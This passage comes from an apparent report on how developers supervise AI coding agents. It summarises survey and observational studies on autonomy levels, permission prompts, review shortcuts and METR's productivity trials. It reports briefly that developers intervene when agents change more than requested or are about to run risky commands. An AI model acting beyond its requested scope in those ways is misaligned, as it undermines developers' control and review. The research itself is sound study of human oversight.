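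Once someone has written the thirty-day rule into the repository, an AI reviewer can check every later change against it. Until then, the pull request should go to a person who knows what the company has promised. Routing by risk can send it to that person if the routing rules cover the right subjects. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. Marking documents as deleted would probably require a new database column, so Gill's rule would send the restore feature to one of these engineers even though each edit looks harmless.

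## Surveys and interviews with developers

Repositories and product logs show what developers did with agents but give only indirect evidence of why. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much they let the agents do alone, why they step in, and how closely they examine an action before approving it (*From Delegation to Action Approval*).

Finding genuine respondents was hard. Wu and colleagues recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants could earn US$6 for a valid response. Of 583 submissions, the researchers removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicate or otherwise invalid. They removed 251 more, all from the social media group, because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes, whereas pilot testers typically took 24. They removed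 another seven after a manual check.

The researchers set the 13-minute minimum after seeing that completion times fell into a fast group and a slow group. It probably excluded some honest people who answered quickly and let through some fake respondents who answered slowly. But the main results were in the same direction among the 79 Prolific respondents, where the minimum had removed nobody. Half of all respondents used agents daily. People who had given up on agents could not take part, so the survey may overstate how willing developers in general are to delegate.

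### Does autonomy depend on the person or the task?

Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). The share who chose 4 or 5 was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers' overall levels explained 27.6% of the variation in all the ratings, and differences between the activities' averages explained 2.1%. Neither explained the remaining 70.3%.

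The 2.1% doesn't mean that the task hardly matters. It measures only how far developers as a group favour one activity over another. In this invented example, each developer's rating depends entirely on the task:

| | Testing | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Developer B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | |

Both developers average 3 and so do both activities, so all the variation would count as left over. Part of the 70.3% may be personal patterns like these. Part of it is measurement error, since someone who hesitates between 3 and 4 might choose differently tomorrow. The rest may come from things the question didn't cover, such as how much damage a mistake would do. Testing can mean checking the colour of a button or checking that the software erases documents on time, and respondents had to give one rating for both. Each person rated each activity only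 once, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

The developer's influence is also weaker than the contrast between 27.6% and 2.1% suggests. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between one person's ratings for two activities, so the autonomy people allow in testing would explain only about 8% of the variation in what they allow in planning. A tool that used one autonomy level for each developer would often be wrong about particular tasks, which is a reason to learn preferences for each action, as Hedwig tries to do.

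### Which work developers would hand over

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI involved in their work and where they didn't. Three language models placed each of 1,535 answers on a five-level scale, and two researchers who coded a sample themselves mostly agreed with the models. In 74% of the answers, developers would at most let AI produce work that takes effect only after they approve it. In another 10%, they would let the work go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

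Developers accepted less autonomy in design and planning than in writing code, and the least in a group of activities that included mentoring, communication and learning. They accepted the most in a category that combined testing, code review and security. Wu and colleagues' respondents kept the most control over planning, but they treated testing and security quite differently from each other, so combining the two hides a distinction that matters for handoffs.

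Developers differed widely here too. The kind of work, developers' attitudes to it and their experience together explained about 7% of the variation, and adding a separate baseline for each developer raised this to 49%.

People who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work at all. Those who identified with a task were less likely to give up final approval, while those who found it demanding were more likely to. These effects were modest, but the last is worrying because students in the air traffic experiment described earlier caught fewer of the software's mistakes when their workload rose. Developers may therefore drop their final check when they are least likely to notice a problem otherwise.

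*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), by several of the same researchers, uses a Microsoft survey from July 2025 that was sent to 8,000 developers and received 860 usable responses. Choudhuri and colleagues also contacted 8,000 developers and received 860 responses before dropping those with too little text. The two papers almost certainly share one survey, so they aren't independent evidence, and the answers Choudhuri and colleagues report are older than their paper's date suggests. Developers also described what they wanted over the next one to three years, which may differ from what they allow now.

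*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 99 experienced developers recruited through AI projects on GitHub. Among those who mentioned following a well-defined plan, 28 thought agents were suited to it and 2 did not. For business logic and work that needs specialist knowledge, 2 thought agents were suitable and 15 did not. For complex tasks, 3 did and 16 did not, but they were judging the models of 2025, and newer agents handle much harder work. Doubts about business logic may last longer, because a more skilled agent still can't supply a missing fact such as the thirty-day promise.

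### Why people step in and when they want to be asked

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer intervened because the agent was about to change files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

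Permission prompts mainly guard against the two less common problems. They can still be justified, because one destructive command can do more harm than many misunderstandings. Prompts and sandboxes may also be why people seldom have to intervene over commands.

Of the developers surveyed, 65% said an agent should check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should check in when instructions are ambiguous. The harness can enforce the first check-in with a list of protected files. The second works only if the agent notices the ambiguity, which it could miss in the restore ticket because the wording seems clear.

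People's wishes partly matched the problems they had met. The table compares respondents who gave a reason for intervening with those who did not.

| Reason for intervening | Check-in wanted | Gave the reason | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misunderstood the task | When instructions are ambiguous | 66% | 40% |
| Agent changed more than requested | When it departs from the plan | 59% | 34% |
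| Agent used too much time or budget | When time or token use exceeds expectations | 63% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers want agents to pause at points where they have seen agents go wrong. That is plausible, but only 14 of the 70 pairs they tested showed a clear link, and some of those links could arise because some people tick more boxes on every question. In a smaller survey by Shukla and colleagues, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

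### Careful with code, less careful with actions

About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. If 67% is exact for the other respondents, the true figure for careful reviewers could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. The survey is therefore too imprecise to establish whether careful reviewers are somewhat stricter about actions, but it does show that many people who read code closely don't review approval requests as closely.

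The measure is also broad. It includes a developer who often approves internet access without close review, even if she studies every command that could delete data. Respondents were least likely to approve access to passwords and other secrets without close review (21%) and most likely to do so for access to the internet and outside services (36%). Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible.

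Respondents who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. Respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of changes, were stricter about four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because the survey asked about both at the same time and the carelessness may have come first. For example, a developer may learn about an incident by causing one through careless approval. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they could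 not adjust for how many prompts each person sees, which could affect both answers. The group that knew of none was also small, at 46 people. Still, warnings alone seem unlikely to make developers read prompts more closely.

### What experienced developers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers split work into small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered from a correction during a run, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

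Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers and found that they kept close control of the agent. Nine, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Three working outside their field didn't always read the code, but closely monitored the agent's decisions and what the program did. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps and never let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. A researcher was present throughout each 45-minute observation, which would make most people more careful than usual.

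Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, also watched developers work, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise agents. Their 19 participants treated monitoring and waiting as separate activities and switched between them during a run. One said of the agent's messages, "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't." Another might do other work or watch YouTube. This may explain why most of Wu and colleagues' respondents say they watch the output while Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees say they rarely monitor, since both groups could be describing an occasional glance.

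Review takes more effort, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology.

The first two would fail on the restore ticket because neither the plan nor the tests mention expiry. The last one undermines even a thorough review. For example, one developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

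Other habits could reveal missing information earlier. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which some developers had the agent interview them about a feature before it wrote a plan. Many also recorded lessons from finished work in files that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. If the thirty-day rule had been in such a file, the agent would have read it before planning the restore button, but the study didn't measure whether these notes reduce errors. Park and colleagues chose the discussions with the most material on supervision, so these habits may be less common elsewhere.

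### How well developers judge their own work

All these accounts depend on people describing themselves accurately. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how accurately developers judge AI's effect on their speed. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

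The result is now history, since the developers mainly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) gives these results, where a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
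| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. METR believes AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say how much more.

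The first trial is therefore poor evidence about the speed of today's agents, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. Those estimates may have become harder to make. Some developers in the second experiment struggled to report how long a task took because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. A team trying to measure how much attention its handoffs take would have the same difficulty, so it would do better to record when people switch to an agent's work than to ask them later.

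In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' finding that 83% of respondents felt agents had reduced their workload. Supervising agents also adds considerable work, since 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People have little reason to exaggerate an admission like that, so the true share may well be higher.

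### What would make developers hand over more

Developers are better placed to say what they want than to estimate their own speed, though getting what they want may help less than they expect. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy and sorted 175 answers into four overlapping groups. Of these answers, 66% asked for agents to be more reliable, and 35% asked for them to be observable, meaning that developers can see what they do and why. Another group, 34% of answers, asked for agents to be bounded, meaning that there are limits on what they can reach or do, and 19% asked for mistakes to be reversible. At least one of observability, bounds and reversibility appeared in 59% of answers.

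Of the 90 respondents who also named one thing they would fix or add, 12% asked for limits, compared with 32% of the same people when the question was about autonomy. Developers seem to see limits more as a condition for delegating than as the improvement they want most. They may also want observability more often than they use it, since only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit what their agents do.

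Limits, visibility and an easy way to undo changes would not be enough for the restore ticket, because someone would still have to notice the mistake. Some people in Wu and colleagues' observable group wanted agents to ask instead of guessing, which comes closest to what would help with that ticket.
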